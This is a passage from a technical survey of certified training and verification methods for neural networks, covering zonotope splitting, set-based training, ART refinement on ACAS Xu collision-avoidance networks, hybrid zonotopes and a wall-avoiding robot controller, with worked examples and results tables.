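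Their own example has two neurons, a centre of (6, 1) and the generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). The first neuron's input lies between 1 and 11, so its sign is settled. The second's lies between −2.5 and 4.5, so there are two parts:

- In the positive part, start from the highest value, 4.5, and reverse the second generator. This lowers the value by 6, but only the first 4.5 of those units stay above zero. RsO therefore keeps 4.5/6, or 75 per cent, of this generator. The new zonotope gives the second neuron values from −1 to 4.5, so a few impossible negative values remain.
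- In the negative part, start from the lowest value, −2.5. Only 2.5 of the 6 units stay below zero, so RsO keeps 42 per cent of the generator. Setting the second neuron to zero leaves a line segment on which the first neuron runs from 1 to 8.67, which is exactly what the network reaches.

RsU looks for zonotopes that lie wholly inside each part. It solves a linear program that maximizes the generators' total length without leaving the original zonotope or crossing zero. In the positive part it keeps 58 per cent of the second generator, and the second neuron then runs from 0 to 4.5. The network reaches every point of this smaller set. A point in the final output where a wrong class scores highest therefore proves that the classifier is not robust, even if the input that produces it is unknown.

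On the running example, RsO returns the exact range [0, 1], whereas a single zonotope gives [0, 1.5]. Kopetzki and Günnemann split sets only on the signs of neurons, one layer at a time inside the network, and training has to recompute the pieces whenever the weights change. The method never divides the input set into cells, so it keeps no partition of the input space that later steps could refine.

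A network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons could need 2¹⁵⁰ pieces, or about 10⁴⁵. The user can therefore set two limits, one on how many pieces a single zonotope may produce at one layer and one on the total. If a zonotope would exceed the first limit, RsO replaces its ReLU output with one box, which discards the dependence between neurons. If the total is too high, RsO keeps the largest pieces and encloses the rest in one box. Both steps preserve soundness. RsU can drop its smallest pieces, since the remaining set is still an under-approximation.

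On a network of this size for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, raising the first limit let RsO certify more images. Raising the total helped only up to 10,000 pieces.

### Robust training for each task

For classification, Kopetzki and Günnemann take the lowest margin against each wrong class over all the pieces. They add a penalty to the cross-entropy when the worst of these margins is negative:

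training loss = cross-entropy + max(0, −worst margin)

The penalty applies only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly, and it disappears once the bounds prove robustness.

Kopetzki and Günnemann compared four kinds of training on Fashion-MNIST. Ordinary training reached 91 per cent accuracy, robust training 92 per cent, and robust retraining of an ordinarily trained network 93 per cent. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and computes no bounds, reached 94 per cent. All three alternatives made the network more robust than ordinary training did, and retraining made it more robust than mixup did on all three shapes of input set they tried. These results are not comparable with those for certified training on CIFAR-10, because they first compressed each 784-pixel image to 30 numbers and perturbed those numbers instead of the pixels.

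For regression, the loss is

training loss = Huber loss + max(0, output width − input width)

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The output width is the difference between the highest and lowest output limits across all pieces. If there are several outputs, the penalty uses the largest width. Only the pieces that reach the highest or lowest limit for that output affect the gradient of the penalty.

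They trained networks on two standard datasets, one for predicting the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, and the other for predicting the noise an aerofoil makes in an air stream. The table gives the test errors.

| Dataset | Inputs | Hidden layers | Ordinary | Mixup | Robust | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | two of 6 neurons | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Airfoil | 5 | one of 5 neurons | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

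Robust training and retraining both produced smaller reachable sets than ordinary training, while mixup seemed to make them larger. The error rises by a fifth on the abalone data and by half on the airfoil data. Kopetzki and Günnemann regard this loss of accuracy as insignificant, but it seems substantial. They do not report the error of the best constant prediction, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in set size comes from flattening the function.

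### A gradient for every output

Set-based training uses a single zonotope without splitting it. The first version of the method, in *End-To-End Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024), computes a gradient for every output in the zonotope. For an output y and target t, the gradient of half the squared error is y − t, so if the outputs form a zonotope with centre c and generators G, their gradients form one with centre c − t and the same generators. The method adds a penalty on the size of the output set and passes the whole set of gradients backwards through the network.

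A weight can only change by one amount per step, so the method has to combine the gradients. It treats the coefficients β of the zonotope as independent random numbers, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and uses the average update. For a single output with generators g₁, g₂, …, this amounts to lowering the average error over the coefficients, if one treats the slopes of the activation lines as fixed:

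½(c − t)² + (g₁² + g₂² + …)/6

The squared error therefore penalises size even without the extra term. However, it is an average and can be far below the worst case. In the running example, the output zonotope is 0.75 + 0.5β₁ − 0.25β₂. With a target of 1, half the squared error is 0.08 on average and 0.5 in the worst case.

The version that Koller and colleagues published in 2025 measures the prediction error only at the centre. For one output, with half the squared error, its loss is

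(1 − τ) · ½(c − t)² + (τ/ε) · √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

where τ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Dividing by ε makes the same τ more comparable across radii, because a larger input set produces a larger output set. The gradient at an output y is then

(1 − τ)(c − t) + (τ/ε) · (y − c)/√(g₁² + g₂² + …)

The second part is zero at the centre and grows with distance from it. In the running example, with ε = 1 and τ = 0.5, the gradient is −0.13 at the centre, 0.55 at the top of the interval and −0.80 at the bottom. Gradient descent moves each output against its gradient, so the top moves down, the bottom moves up and the centre moves slightly towards the target. These gradients are the ordinary derivatives of the loss with respect to the centre and the generators, stored together as a zonotope.

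### Set-based results on images

All the experiments that Koller and colleagues report are on classification. In the first version, they trained a fully connected MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 250 neurons and tested it at ε = 0.01:

| Training | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9 | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 98.2 | 96.8 | 4.4 |
| Set-based | 96.6 | 95.5 | 95.2 |

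Set-based training lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and makes almost every correct answer provable. At ε = 0.1, however, the same network reaches only 33.7 per cent clean and 6.2 per cent certified accuracy. Koller and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors that build up from layer to layer and distort the gradients. The result is close to the constant-function problem, since a classifier that ignores its input would be right about 10 per cent of the time.

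The later version handles large sets better. It can carry the approximation errors forward as plain intervals, which saves memory, and build a smaller input set from several adversarial attacks, with one generator per attack. This smaller set may not cover the whole ball, so, as with SABR, certification requires a separate check afterwards. Koller and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could verify around each of 1,000 MNIST images. The average was 0.178 for set-based training, 0.179 for SABR and 0.186 for IBP, with standard deviations of about 0.05, so the three methods are practically equal on this measure.

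The effect of the size penalty is clearest on CIFAR-10, where they trained a small convolutional network with ε = 2/255 and varied τ:

| τ | Clean (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.4 | 32.0 |
| 0.005 | 60.0 | 38.5 |
| 0.1 | 54.9 | 41.6 |
| 0.3 | 45.6 | 36.1 |

Increasing τ up to 0.1 lowers clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy. Beyond that, both fall, because an image must be classified correctly to be certified.

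Training with zonotopes also worked slightly better than training with intervals here. On MNIST, set-based training certified 97.1 per cent of the images with zonotopes and 96.0 per cent with intervals (IBP). Jovanović and colleagues had found that intervals did much better, but they used three times the radius and a different loss. The tighter bounds from zonotopes may therefore hurt training only when the sets are large.

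Set-based training requires a moderate amount of extra computation. An epoch on MNIST took 61 seconds, compared with 52 for SABR, 20 for IBP and 6 for ordinary training. Because the trained networks have small output sets, fast bounding methods can verify them without branch-and-bound.

### How little is known about regression

Koller and colleagues point out that their first version would work for regression without modification, because the squared error and the cross-entropy have gradients of the same form. They did not test this. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, later introduced a loss specifically for regression:

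½(c − t)² + (η/ε) · ln(output width)

where η is a weight. The logarithm has no lower limit, so a constant network, whose output width is zero, has a loss of minus infinity. In the example with two data points, gradient descent can still settle near the right slope if η/ε is small. At η/ε = 0.1 it can stop at a slope of 1.95, but if η/ε is above 1, nothing stops the slope from falling to zero.

Wendl and colleagues use this loss to train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward an agent will collect. They report that their agents remain verifiable under perturbations up to nine times larger than those for agents with standard training. This is good evidence that a set-based regression loss can be useful in control. But the comparison measures the agents' behaviour, so it provides little evidence about how accurately a robust network predicts a quantity from data.

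The direct evidence on that question comes from Kopetzki and Günnemann's experiments on two datasets. Their abalone network has 103 weights and biases and their airfoil network has 36, compared with 575,260 in the MNIST network that Koller and colleagues trained. Image classification research has many competing methods, shared benchmarks and an agreed measure, certified accuracy, but different tuning can still reverse the ranking of two methods. Regression has no agreed tolerance, and these two experiments report no certified error on test data that others could try to improve.

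More recent work has not filled this gap. Zhang and Frank still say that robustness has been explored less in regression than in classification, and note that some earlier methods avoided the problem by turning regression into classification. Their certificate also uses the gradient of the averaged network, which makes the bound exact for linear functions. They tested it on predicting the angle of rotated MNIST digits, where it certified larger radii than the best earlier method. However, the certificate is estimated from random samples, so it holds only with high probability, and it applies to the averaged network instead of the original one.

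The existing experiments show that training can shrink a regression network's reachable sets, but not how much accuracy a network would have to give up for a useful guarantee on a realistic problem. None of them split the input space itself during training, although the abalone and airfoil problems, with eight and five inputs, are small enough to allow it.

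## Refining the partition while the network is trained

Splitting the input set during training can stop a loose bound from changing weights that are already correct. The network from the earlier sections, y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) with x between −1 and 1, satisfies the requirement y ≤ 1.6 because its largest output is 1. But IBP over the whole interval gives an upper bound of 2. If the training loss is the amount by which this bound exceeds 1.6, the loss is 0.4, and gradient descent will change the network to reduce it.

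Suppose training changes only the output weight of the first neuron, which starts at 1. The IBP bound is twice this weight, so the weight has to fall to 0.8. The output then drops from 1 to 0.8 at x = 0 and from 1 to 0.6 at x = 1. If the original outputs were right, training has made the network less accurate unnecessarily. With four cells of width 0.5, the highest bound is 1.5, so the loss is zero and the weights don't change.

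Smaller cells also help when the loss cannot reach zero at the original weights. IBP cannot prove y ≤ 1 at any cell width, as an earlier section showed, but training can make the proof succeed by lowering the same weight. The smaller the cells, the less the weight has to change:

| Cells | Weight needed to prove y ≤ 1 | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Width 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
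| Width 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Width 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

### The ART algorithm

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), short for abstraction refinement-guided training, combines recursive splitting with gradient descent. "Abstraction refinement" here means splitting cells to tighten their bounds.

The user supplies one or more properties, each consisting of a box of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet everywhere in that box. The condition can join linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The box contains encounters in which another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards one's own aircraft, with both moving fast. The network must not give its highest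 score to "clear of conflict", the advisory that no turn is needed, so at least one of the four turning advisories must score higher.

To train on such a condition, ART measures the distance from an output to the nearest output that meets it. If the condition joins two parts with "and", ART uses the larger of their distances, and if it joins them with "or", the smaller. The correctness loss of a cell is the largest distance anywhere in the over-approximation of its outputs. With interval bounds, the loss for the aircraft property is, up to a constant factor,

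max(0, u₀ − max(l₁, l₂, l₃, l₄))

where u₀ is the upper limit of the clear-of-conflict score and l₁ to l₄ are the lower limits of the turning scores. The total correctness loss is the sum over all cells.

This property rules out one advisory but doesn't specify which turn is correct. The network has to learn that from labelled examples, so ART also uses an ordinary accuracy loss. Training repeats these steps:

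1. Bound the outputs over every cell, add up the correctness losses, and compute the accuracy loss on the training data.
2. If the correctness loss is zero and the accuracy loss is below a chosen limit, stop and return the network.
3. Otherwise, take a gradient step on the sum of the two losses.
4. Select the k cells with the largest correctness losses and halve each one, choosing the side by the sensitivity rule with the gradient of the loss.
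5. Go back to step 1 with the new weights and cells.

When ART stops, it has proved the property for the weights it returns, because the cells still cover the original box and a zero loss means that every output in their over-approximations is allowed. Unlike SABR, ART needs no separate verifier afterwards.

Lin and colleagues illustrate ART with a small network for a car. The network receives the relative speed and direction of an object and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". The property requires "report" to score higher for any object in front of the car that is stationary or approaching. At the initial weights, "ignore" can lead by up to 6.375, but interval bounds on the undivided input box give 11.875. Halving both sides of the box lowers the highest bound to 9.125. Further splitting can bring the bound closer to 6.375, but the weights have to change to remove the violation itself.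 ART reached zero loss after 11 iterations, with 76 cells.

The algorithm can still change correct weights before the cells are small enough to prove the property. In the running example, proving y ≤ 1.6 would take two rounds of splitting, each with a gradient step. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues split the input boxes into as many as 5,000 cells before they began to update the weights. They then split as many as 200 more cells in each epoch, for at most 100 epochs. They also replaced IBP with DeepPoly, a form of linear bound propagation similar to CROWN.

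### Scores and advisories in ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu combines regression with classification. Its designers computed a table that scores each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right) in about 120 million situations. The table is more than two gigabytes, too large for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a network to approximate the table with about a thousandth of the storage.

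The network predicts the five scores, which is regression, and the system then chooses the advisory with the best score, which is classification. (Some versions store costs, so the lowest number is best.) A small regression error can change the choice. If the true scores of two advisories are 10 and 9.5, errors of 0.3 can turn them into 9.7 and 9.8. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, measured both kinds of error on networks for a related system. The typical score error was 3.69 on a range of 424, less than 1 per cent, but the networks chose the wrong advisory in 5.6 per cent of situations.

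Training the network only to choose the right advisory doesn't solve the problem, because the sizes of the scores matter. Sensors are imperfect, so the system considers several possible positions of the other aircraft, averages each advisory's scores over them and chooses the advisory with the best average. Suppose that two positions are equally likely. In one, "clear of conflict" beats "weak left" by 1 point, and in the other, "weak left" wins by 8, so the average favours "weak left". A network that predicted leads of 8 and 1 instead would choose correctly in each position, but its average would favour "clear of conflict".

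Julian and colleagues therefore used a squared error that penalises underestimating the best advisory, or overestimating any other, more heavily than an error in the opposite direction. This loss preserved 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72 to 74 per cent for the ordinary squared error.

The standard verification benchmark contains 45 such networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Their five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Researchers test them against ten safety properties, though each network has to satisfy only some of the properties.

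### Results with and without splitting

Earlier verification work had reported that 36 of the 45 networks violated at least one property and the other nine were safe. The original training data are not public, so Lin and colleagues sampled 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points for each network and labelled each point with the original network's advisory. Accuracy here means agreement with the original network, so the original network scores 100 per cent.

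| Networks | Splitting | Proved safe (%) | Lowest accuracy (%) | Mean accuracy (%) | Highest accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unsafe | yes | 100 | 90.4 | 96.1 | 98.7 |
| 36 unsafe | no | 94.4 | 87.9 | 94.5 | 98.2 |
| 9 safe | yes | 100 | 93.8 | 96.3 | 99.9 |
| 9 safe | no | 88.9 | 86.3 | 94.3 | 99.9 |

Splitting made every proof succeed and raised mean accuracy by nearly two points, but it increased the average training time from 58 to 69 seconds per network. Training without splitting had already produced safe networks in most cases, so the benefit on this benchmark is modest. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from splitting during training, because the networks trained with splitting started with up to 5,000 cells.

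The nine safe networks are a better test of the method's side effects because they had no violations to remove. ART still changed the advisory at nearly 4 per cent of the test points. Some of these changes may come from retraining on a small sample, but they are also consistent with the running example, in which a loose bound causes training to change a correct network.

The accuracy figures cover only the classification half of the task. Lin and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on the chosen advisory and did not report errors in the scores. A retrained network could therefore agree with the original on 96 per cent of advisories and still give inaccurate averages of the scores when the other aircraft's position is uncertain.

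In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues reran ART on the unsafe networks. They counted 35 of these and attributed the usual figure of 36 to rounding errors. ART repaired 33 without splitting and all 35 with it, and mean accuracy was again about 95 and 96 per cent respectively. Accuracy fell sharply early in training, in some cases below 20 per cent, and then recovered. On one network, ART greatly changed the outputs in regions where two of the properties already held.

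Splitting made a much larger difference on the Collision Detection benchmark, where a network with six inputs predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Each of the 500 properties requires the prediction to stay the same throughout a small box around one input.

| Network | Properties proved | Accuracy (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 328 of 500 | 99.9 | – |
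| ART without splitting | 420 of 500 | 86.3 | 419 |
| ART with splitting | 481 of 500 | 96.8 | 583 |

Splitting added 61 proofs and recovered more than ten points of accuracy, but the correctness loss never reached zero. After 100 epochs, training had settled in a local minimum with 19 properties unproved. The proofs of the other 481 properties remain valid because each depends only on the cells of its own property.

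A simpler approach is to train on individual inputs that violate a property. Lin and colleagues tried this on eight ACAS Xu networks, using either 5,000 points sampled from the properties' input boxes or violations found by a verifier. Both versions failed to enforce the properties in most cases. This doesn't rule out the general approach. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) study a stricter version that removes every violation found so far before searching for the next. In experiments that included ACAS Xu networks, they found no practical obstacle to using ordinary verifiers this way.

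Leino and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and add a final layer that checks the properties each time the network runs and reorders the scores if the output breaks one. The layer guaranteed safety for all 45 networks, kept 100 per cent agreement on the test points and took about a quarter of a millisecond per input. Agreement was perfect because no violation in the test set required a different advisory. The layer handles only conditions on the order of the scores, so it can enforce nine of the ten properties. For these, it is a strong alternative to retraining.

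None of these results proves that aircraft following the advisories will avoid each other, because each property concerns a single output. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) analyses the networks and the aircraft's motion together but could not prove safety for every starting state.

### How refinement can fail

A verifier can discard a cell once it has proved the property there, because the weights are fixed. During training, the next gradient step may invalidate the proof. In the running example, the cell [0.5, 1] has an IBP bound of 1.5, which proves y ≤ 1.6. If a gradient step on the accuracy loss raises the first output weight from 1 to 1.1, the bound rises to 1.7 and the proof fails, although the property still holds because the largest output is 1.2. Cutting the cell at 0.75 gives bounds of 1.43 and 1.45 on the two halves, which proves the property again.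 ART therefore recomputes the loss of every cell at every step, including cells where it has already proved the property.

Training therefore takes more computation as the partition grows. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the number of cells could rise from 5,000 to about 25,000. The measured increase in training time was small, probably because a graphics processor can bound many cells at once. But the number of cells needed for a given resolution still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. ART also never merges cells, so it keeps those it created for earlier weights even if they are no longer useful. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024), which a later section covers, reuses such cells by passing them to the final verifier.

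Splitting also changes the loss abruptly without any change to the network. Because ART sums the losses of all cells, the total can rise even when the bounds get tighter. The table shows this for the running example with IBP and equal cells. The network satisfies y ≤ 1.2 but violates y ≤ 0.9.

| Number of cells | Total loss for y ≤ 1.2 | Total loss for y ≤ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
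| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

Splitting removes the excess for the true property, and the loss falls towards zero. For the false property, more and more cells have the same violation, so the correctness loss grows relative to the accuracy loss. This may contribute to the early drop in accuracy that Yang and colleagues observed, although they did not test this explanation. Lin and colleagues note that the terms of the sum can have different positive weights without affecting soundness. Weighting each cell by its volume would stop this growth.

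The jumps also make optimisation harder. ART uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that averages gradients over recent steps, so after a split its updates still depend partly on gradients from the old partition. Splitting can also loosen linear bounds, as the example with CROWN showed.

The correctness loss is not guaranteed to reach zero. The properties may contradict one another, the network may be too small to satisfy them all, or gradient descent may get stuck, as it did on Collision Detection. Training on individual violations has no general guarantee of terminating either. Boetius and colleagues prove that it terminates for some simpler models, such as linear regression and single ReLU neurons. For ReLU networks, they show that it may run forever if the set of inputs is unbounded, but it is not yet known whether it always terminates for bounded boxes such as those of ACAS Xu.

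### Computing the reachable set exactly

If looseness causes unnecessary changes, computing the reachable set exactly would avoid them. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions, so its exact reachable set is a union of simple pieces. Yang and colleagues compute these pieces and find the parts that violate a property. Their training loss then moves the corners of the unsafe parts towards the nearest safe outputs. This repaired all 35 unsafe ACAS Xu networks without training data and kept a mean accuracy of 99.7 per cent. A version that also used training data reached 99.8 per cent.

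The gap of more than three points between this method and ART suggests that loose bounds account for much of ART's drop in accuracy. However, the two methods also use different loss functions and training settings. Exact analysis is also slow for large input boxes. For 33 of the networks, it took 66 seconds on average, slightly less than ART. The other two networks have properties that cover much larger boxes. Exact analysis took about one hour for one and two hours for the other, while ART with splitting took about 90 seconds for each.

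Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, avoid listing the pieces one by one. A hybrid zonotope extends an ordinary zonotope with coefficients that can take only two values:

{ c + Gβ + Hs : Aβ + Bs = b, each βᵢ between −1 and 1, each sⱼ either −1 or 1 }

The coefficients in s act as switches. Each setting of the switches selects one piece, so a single formula can describe a non-convex set with exponentially many pieces. Every ReLU adds one switch for the sign of its input, along with four ordinary generators and three equations, so the description grows only linearly with the number of neurons.

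The method then checks whether the reachable set overlaps a set of unsafe outputs. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how to adjust the network, so Chung and Kousik also compute the factor r by which the input set would have to be scaled for its outputs to just touch the unsafe set. The loss is 1 − r, and the network is safe when r is greater than 1. Suppose outputs of 0.4 or less are unsafe in the running example. As the interval [−r, r] grows, the output first reaches 0.4 at x = −0.6, so r is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Raising the bias of the first neuron from 1 to 1.5 would raise r to 1.1 and make the network safe.

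Finding r exactly requires solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only certain values. Its solution may not change when the weights change slightly, so its gradient can be zero or undefined. To compute a gradient, Chung and Kousik let the switches take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program with a small smoothing term. Every five steps, they check for an overlap by solving a mixed-integer program with the switches restricted to their original values, and they stop training if there is none.

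The training signal is still approximate, and only the stopping test is exact. That test is enough to prevent the error in the opening example, because running it before training would show that the network already satisfies y ≤ 1.6 and needs no training. ART could use an exact verifier in the same way, but would be somewhat slower.

Chung and Kousik tested the method on networks with two inputs, two outputs and up to 240 hidden neurons. It moved the reachable set out of the unsafe region in every case. With 20 neurons, this took 0.11 seconds, compared with 1,598 seconds for their earlier method, whose description of the set grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With 240 neurons in one layer, it took 48 seconds.

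Most of that time is spent computing the gradient, which requires inverting large matrices, so the work grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. One training step took 1.2 seconds with 120 neurons and 11.9 seconds with 240, while an exact check of the larger network took only 0.3 seconds. At that rate, a step for a 300-neuron ACAS Xu network would take over 20 seconds. The exact check could become the bottleneck for other networks, since its worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of switches.

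Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs, even if they have many neurons, whereas the computation needed for a hybrid zonotope depends mainly on the number of neurons. Chung and Kousik's method also works only for fully connected ReLU networks, is sensitive to its settings and cannot determine whether a safe solution exists. For their speed tests, they do not report how well the repaired networks still approximate the function they had learned, so it is unclear whether exact checking preserves accuracy as well in these tests as it did for Yang and colleagues on ACAS Xu.

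## From classification to control: a robot that must avoid walls

A controller reads the state of a system, such as a robot's position, and returns an action, such as a velocity. Whether an action is safe depends on where it takes the system, so bounding the network's outputs is only part of a safety proof.

The guarantee has to cover a whole region of states, not just small balls around data points. The bound also has to pass through the dynamics, the rule f that gives the next state from the current state z and the network's action φ(z):

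next state = f(z, φ(z))

Bounding φ over a cell of states gives a range of actions. A second bounding step combines this range with the cell to give a range of next states, which must satisfy the safety requirement.

Control also lacks labels. The best action can change from one position to the next, and near a wall a left turn and a right turn may both be safe. Recorded data can show what an expert did at some states, but at all other states the only requirement is that the next state be safe. The training loss therefore has to measure how far the next states extend into the unsafe region.

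Splitting, however, is much easier, because a robot on a flat floor has only two coordinates and a heading. Halving every side of a cell therefore gives eight smaller cells, and a few thousand cells can cover a room at a useful resolution.

*Failing with Grace* (Vlantis and Zavlanos, 2021) uses subdivision-based reachability analysis to train a controller for a robot that must reach a goal without hitting walls. Training does not have to remove every violation, and the method bounds the size of any that remain.

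### Covering the safe positions

The robot is a polygon that can move and turn on a floor with polygonal walls and obstacles. Its position p = (x, y, θ) includes the heading θ. A position is safe if the whole robot fits inside the workspace, which is the free floor space. The set of safe positions usually has a complicated shape, because a long robot may fit through a gap at one heading but not at another. Vlantis and Zavlanos therefore cover this set with cells.

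To classify a cell, the algorithm computes two areas of floor. The outer area contains every point the robot occupies at some position in the cell. The inner area contains only points the robot occupies at every position in the cell. If the outer area lies inside the workspace, every position in the cell is safe. If the inner area extends outside the workspace, every position is unsafe, and the algorithm discards the cell. It calls all other cells mixed and halves them until they reach a minimum size.

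Suppose the robot is a one-metre rod that moves along a line, with a wall at 0. Its centre has to stay at 0.5 or above.

| Range of the centre | Outer area | Inner area | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 0.8 | unsafe |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.1 to 1.0 | 0.0 to 0.9 | mixed |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 1.1 | 0.1 to 1.0 | safe |

The mixed cell contains only one safe position, 0.5, but the algorithm has to keep the cell so that the cover includes every safe position. The final cover consists of safe cells of various sizes and a layer of small mixed cells along the boundary.

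### The positions one step ahead

The next task is to bound where the robot can go from each cell. Vlantis and Zavlanos use IBP to bound the network's actions over the cell, then pass both the cell and the action bounds through the dynamics. In their experiments, the robot moves by a small multiple of the action,

next position = p + 0.01 φ(p)

so the method adds 0.01 times the action interval to the cell. The result is a box that contains every position the robot can reach in one step.

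This addition loses precision even if the action bounds are exact. Suppose a robot on a line is safe anywhere from 0 to 4, and at each step it moves half the remaining distance to a goal at 2. From a position x it moves by (2 − x)/2, so its next position always lies between 1 and 3. Over the single cell [0, 4], the moves range from −1 to 1, and adding [−1, 1] to [0, 4] gives [−1, 5]. This box extends past both walls because it includes impossible combinations, such as a start at 0 with a move of −1, which the controller makes only at 4.

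Splitting the positions [0, 4] at 2 removes the false alarm, because both intervals of next positions then stay between the walls. From [0, 2], the moves lie in [0, 1], so the next positions lie in [0, 3]. From [2, 4], the moves lie in [−1, 0], so the next positions lie in [1, 4].

### Refining and retraining

The full method alternates between adjusting the cells and adjusting the weights:

1. Train the network to imitate recorded actions, using the squared error.
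2. Build the cover of the safe positions.
3. Bound the next positions from every cell, then split or merge cells.
4. Update the weights to reduce the imitation loss plus a penalty for next positions outside the safe cells.
5. Return to step 3, for a fixed number of rounds.

In step 3, the method computes the outer area of the robot for all the next positions in a cell's box. If the part of this area outside the workspace exceeds a tolerance, the method halves the cell, unless the cell is already at the minimum size. The experiments set the tolerance at 0.01 square metres, the area of a square with ten-centimetre sides. If a cell and its sibling both pass the test, and the cell they came from would pass too, the method merges them, which ART does not do.

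This rule concentrates the small cells where the robot might hit something. In the middle of a room, even a loose bound shows that the next step is safe, so the cells there can stay large.

The penalty in step 4 compares the volume of each box of next positions with the volume of the part that lies in safe cells:

V = (volume of the box)^(1/3) − (volume inside safe cells)^(1/3)

The total penalty is the sum of V² over all cells. Without the cube roots, small boxes would contribute very little. For example, if a box has sides of 0.1 and a tenth of it lies outside the safe cells, the plain difference in volume is 0.0001, while V is about 0.0035. To combine metres with angles, the method counts a full turn as one metre.

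When a box lies entirely outside the safe cells, the second term is zero, and moving the box slightly leaves V unchanged. Gradient descent can then reduce V only by shrinking the box, and the gradient does not indicate the direction of the safe region. ART's distance-based loss does not have this problem.

If the penalty reached zero, every step that starts in the cover would end in a safe cell. The safe cells belong to the cover, so the next step would also end in a safe cell, and so on. The robot would therefore be safe at every future time step, even though the method checks only one step ahead.

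### Where the splitting comes from

The 2021 paper says it extends "subdivision-based reachability analysis algorithms" for training robust networks, and cites CROWN and CROWN-IBP as examples. This is misleading because neither method subdivides the input set. CROWN is a precedent for computing bounds, and CROWN-IBP for training against them. Vlantis and Zavlanos also borrow a training technique from CROWN-IBP, which gradually increases the radius of the ball. They gradually increase the weight of the penalty from zero.

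The paper also describes these methods as "for regression and classification". That description would fit the work of Kopetzki and Günnemann better, since they split sets during training for both tasks, but the paper does not cite them.

The splitting comes partly from partition-based verification. For its interval bounds, the paper cites the uniform-grid verifier of Xiang and colleagues. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* applies a similar partition to trained controllers. Both methods leave the network's weights unchanged.

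The other source is robot path planning, which used recursive subdivision long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *A Subdivision Algorithm in Configuration Space for Findpath with Rotation*, Brooks and Lozano-Perez (1982) used it to plan paths for an object that moves and turns among polygonal obstacles. The cover that Vlantis and Zavlanos use comes from a later planner, which Zhu and Latombe (1989) describe in *New Heuristic Algorithms for Efficient Hierarchical Path Planning*.

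That planner labels cells as empty, full or mixed and looks for a chain of adjacent empty cells from the start to the goal. If it finds only a chain that includes mixed cells, it splits the mixed cells and searches again. When a mixed cell becomes too small to split, the planner relabels it as full and treats it as an obstacle. The planner may therefore miss a narrow passage, but any path it finds is safe. Vlantis and Zavlanos instead keep the smallest mixed cells in the cover, because they want to bound the controller's behaviour at every safe position. They leave these cells out only when they define where the next step may end.

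The conference version of the paper, by Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023), drops the sentence about subdivision-based algorithms and lists a comparison with ART as future work.

### Results for three controllers

Vlantis and Zavlanos tested the method on a simulated rectangular robot in a workspace with two rooms joined by a corridor. A path planner supplied 500 collision-free paths from random starting positions to a goal in one of the rooms. They trained three controllers with tanh activations and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, then retrained each for 50 rounds. The minimum size was 0.1 by 0.1 metres for fine cells and 0.25 by 0.25 metres for coarse cells, with a 36-degree range of headings for both.

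| | Three hidden layers, fine cells | Three hidden layers, coarse cells | Two hidden layers, fine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in the first cover | 5,434 | 1,046 | 5,434 |
| Cells after the first refinement | 6,990 | 1,180 | 5,536 |
| Change in unsafe volume | −84.6% | −54.4% | −30.9% |
| Change in number of violating cells | −31.6% | −15.3% | −9.5% |
| Imitation loss before and after | 3.42 → 3.67 | 3.42 → 3.61 | 3.53 → 3.79 |

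The unsafe volume is the volume of all computed next positions outside the safe cells. A cell is violating if its next positions break the safety requirement.

A uniform grid at the finer resolution would need about 14,000 cells, so the method uses about 50 per cent fewer for the deeper network and 60 per cent fewer for the shallower one. Those 14,000 cells imply a floor area of about 14 square metres. A uniform grid at the coarser resolution would cover this area with about 2,240 cells, and the coarse cover uses close to half that number.

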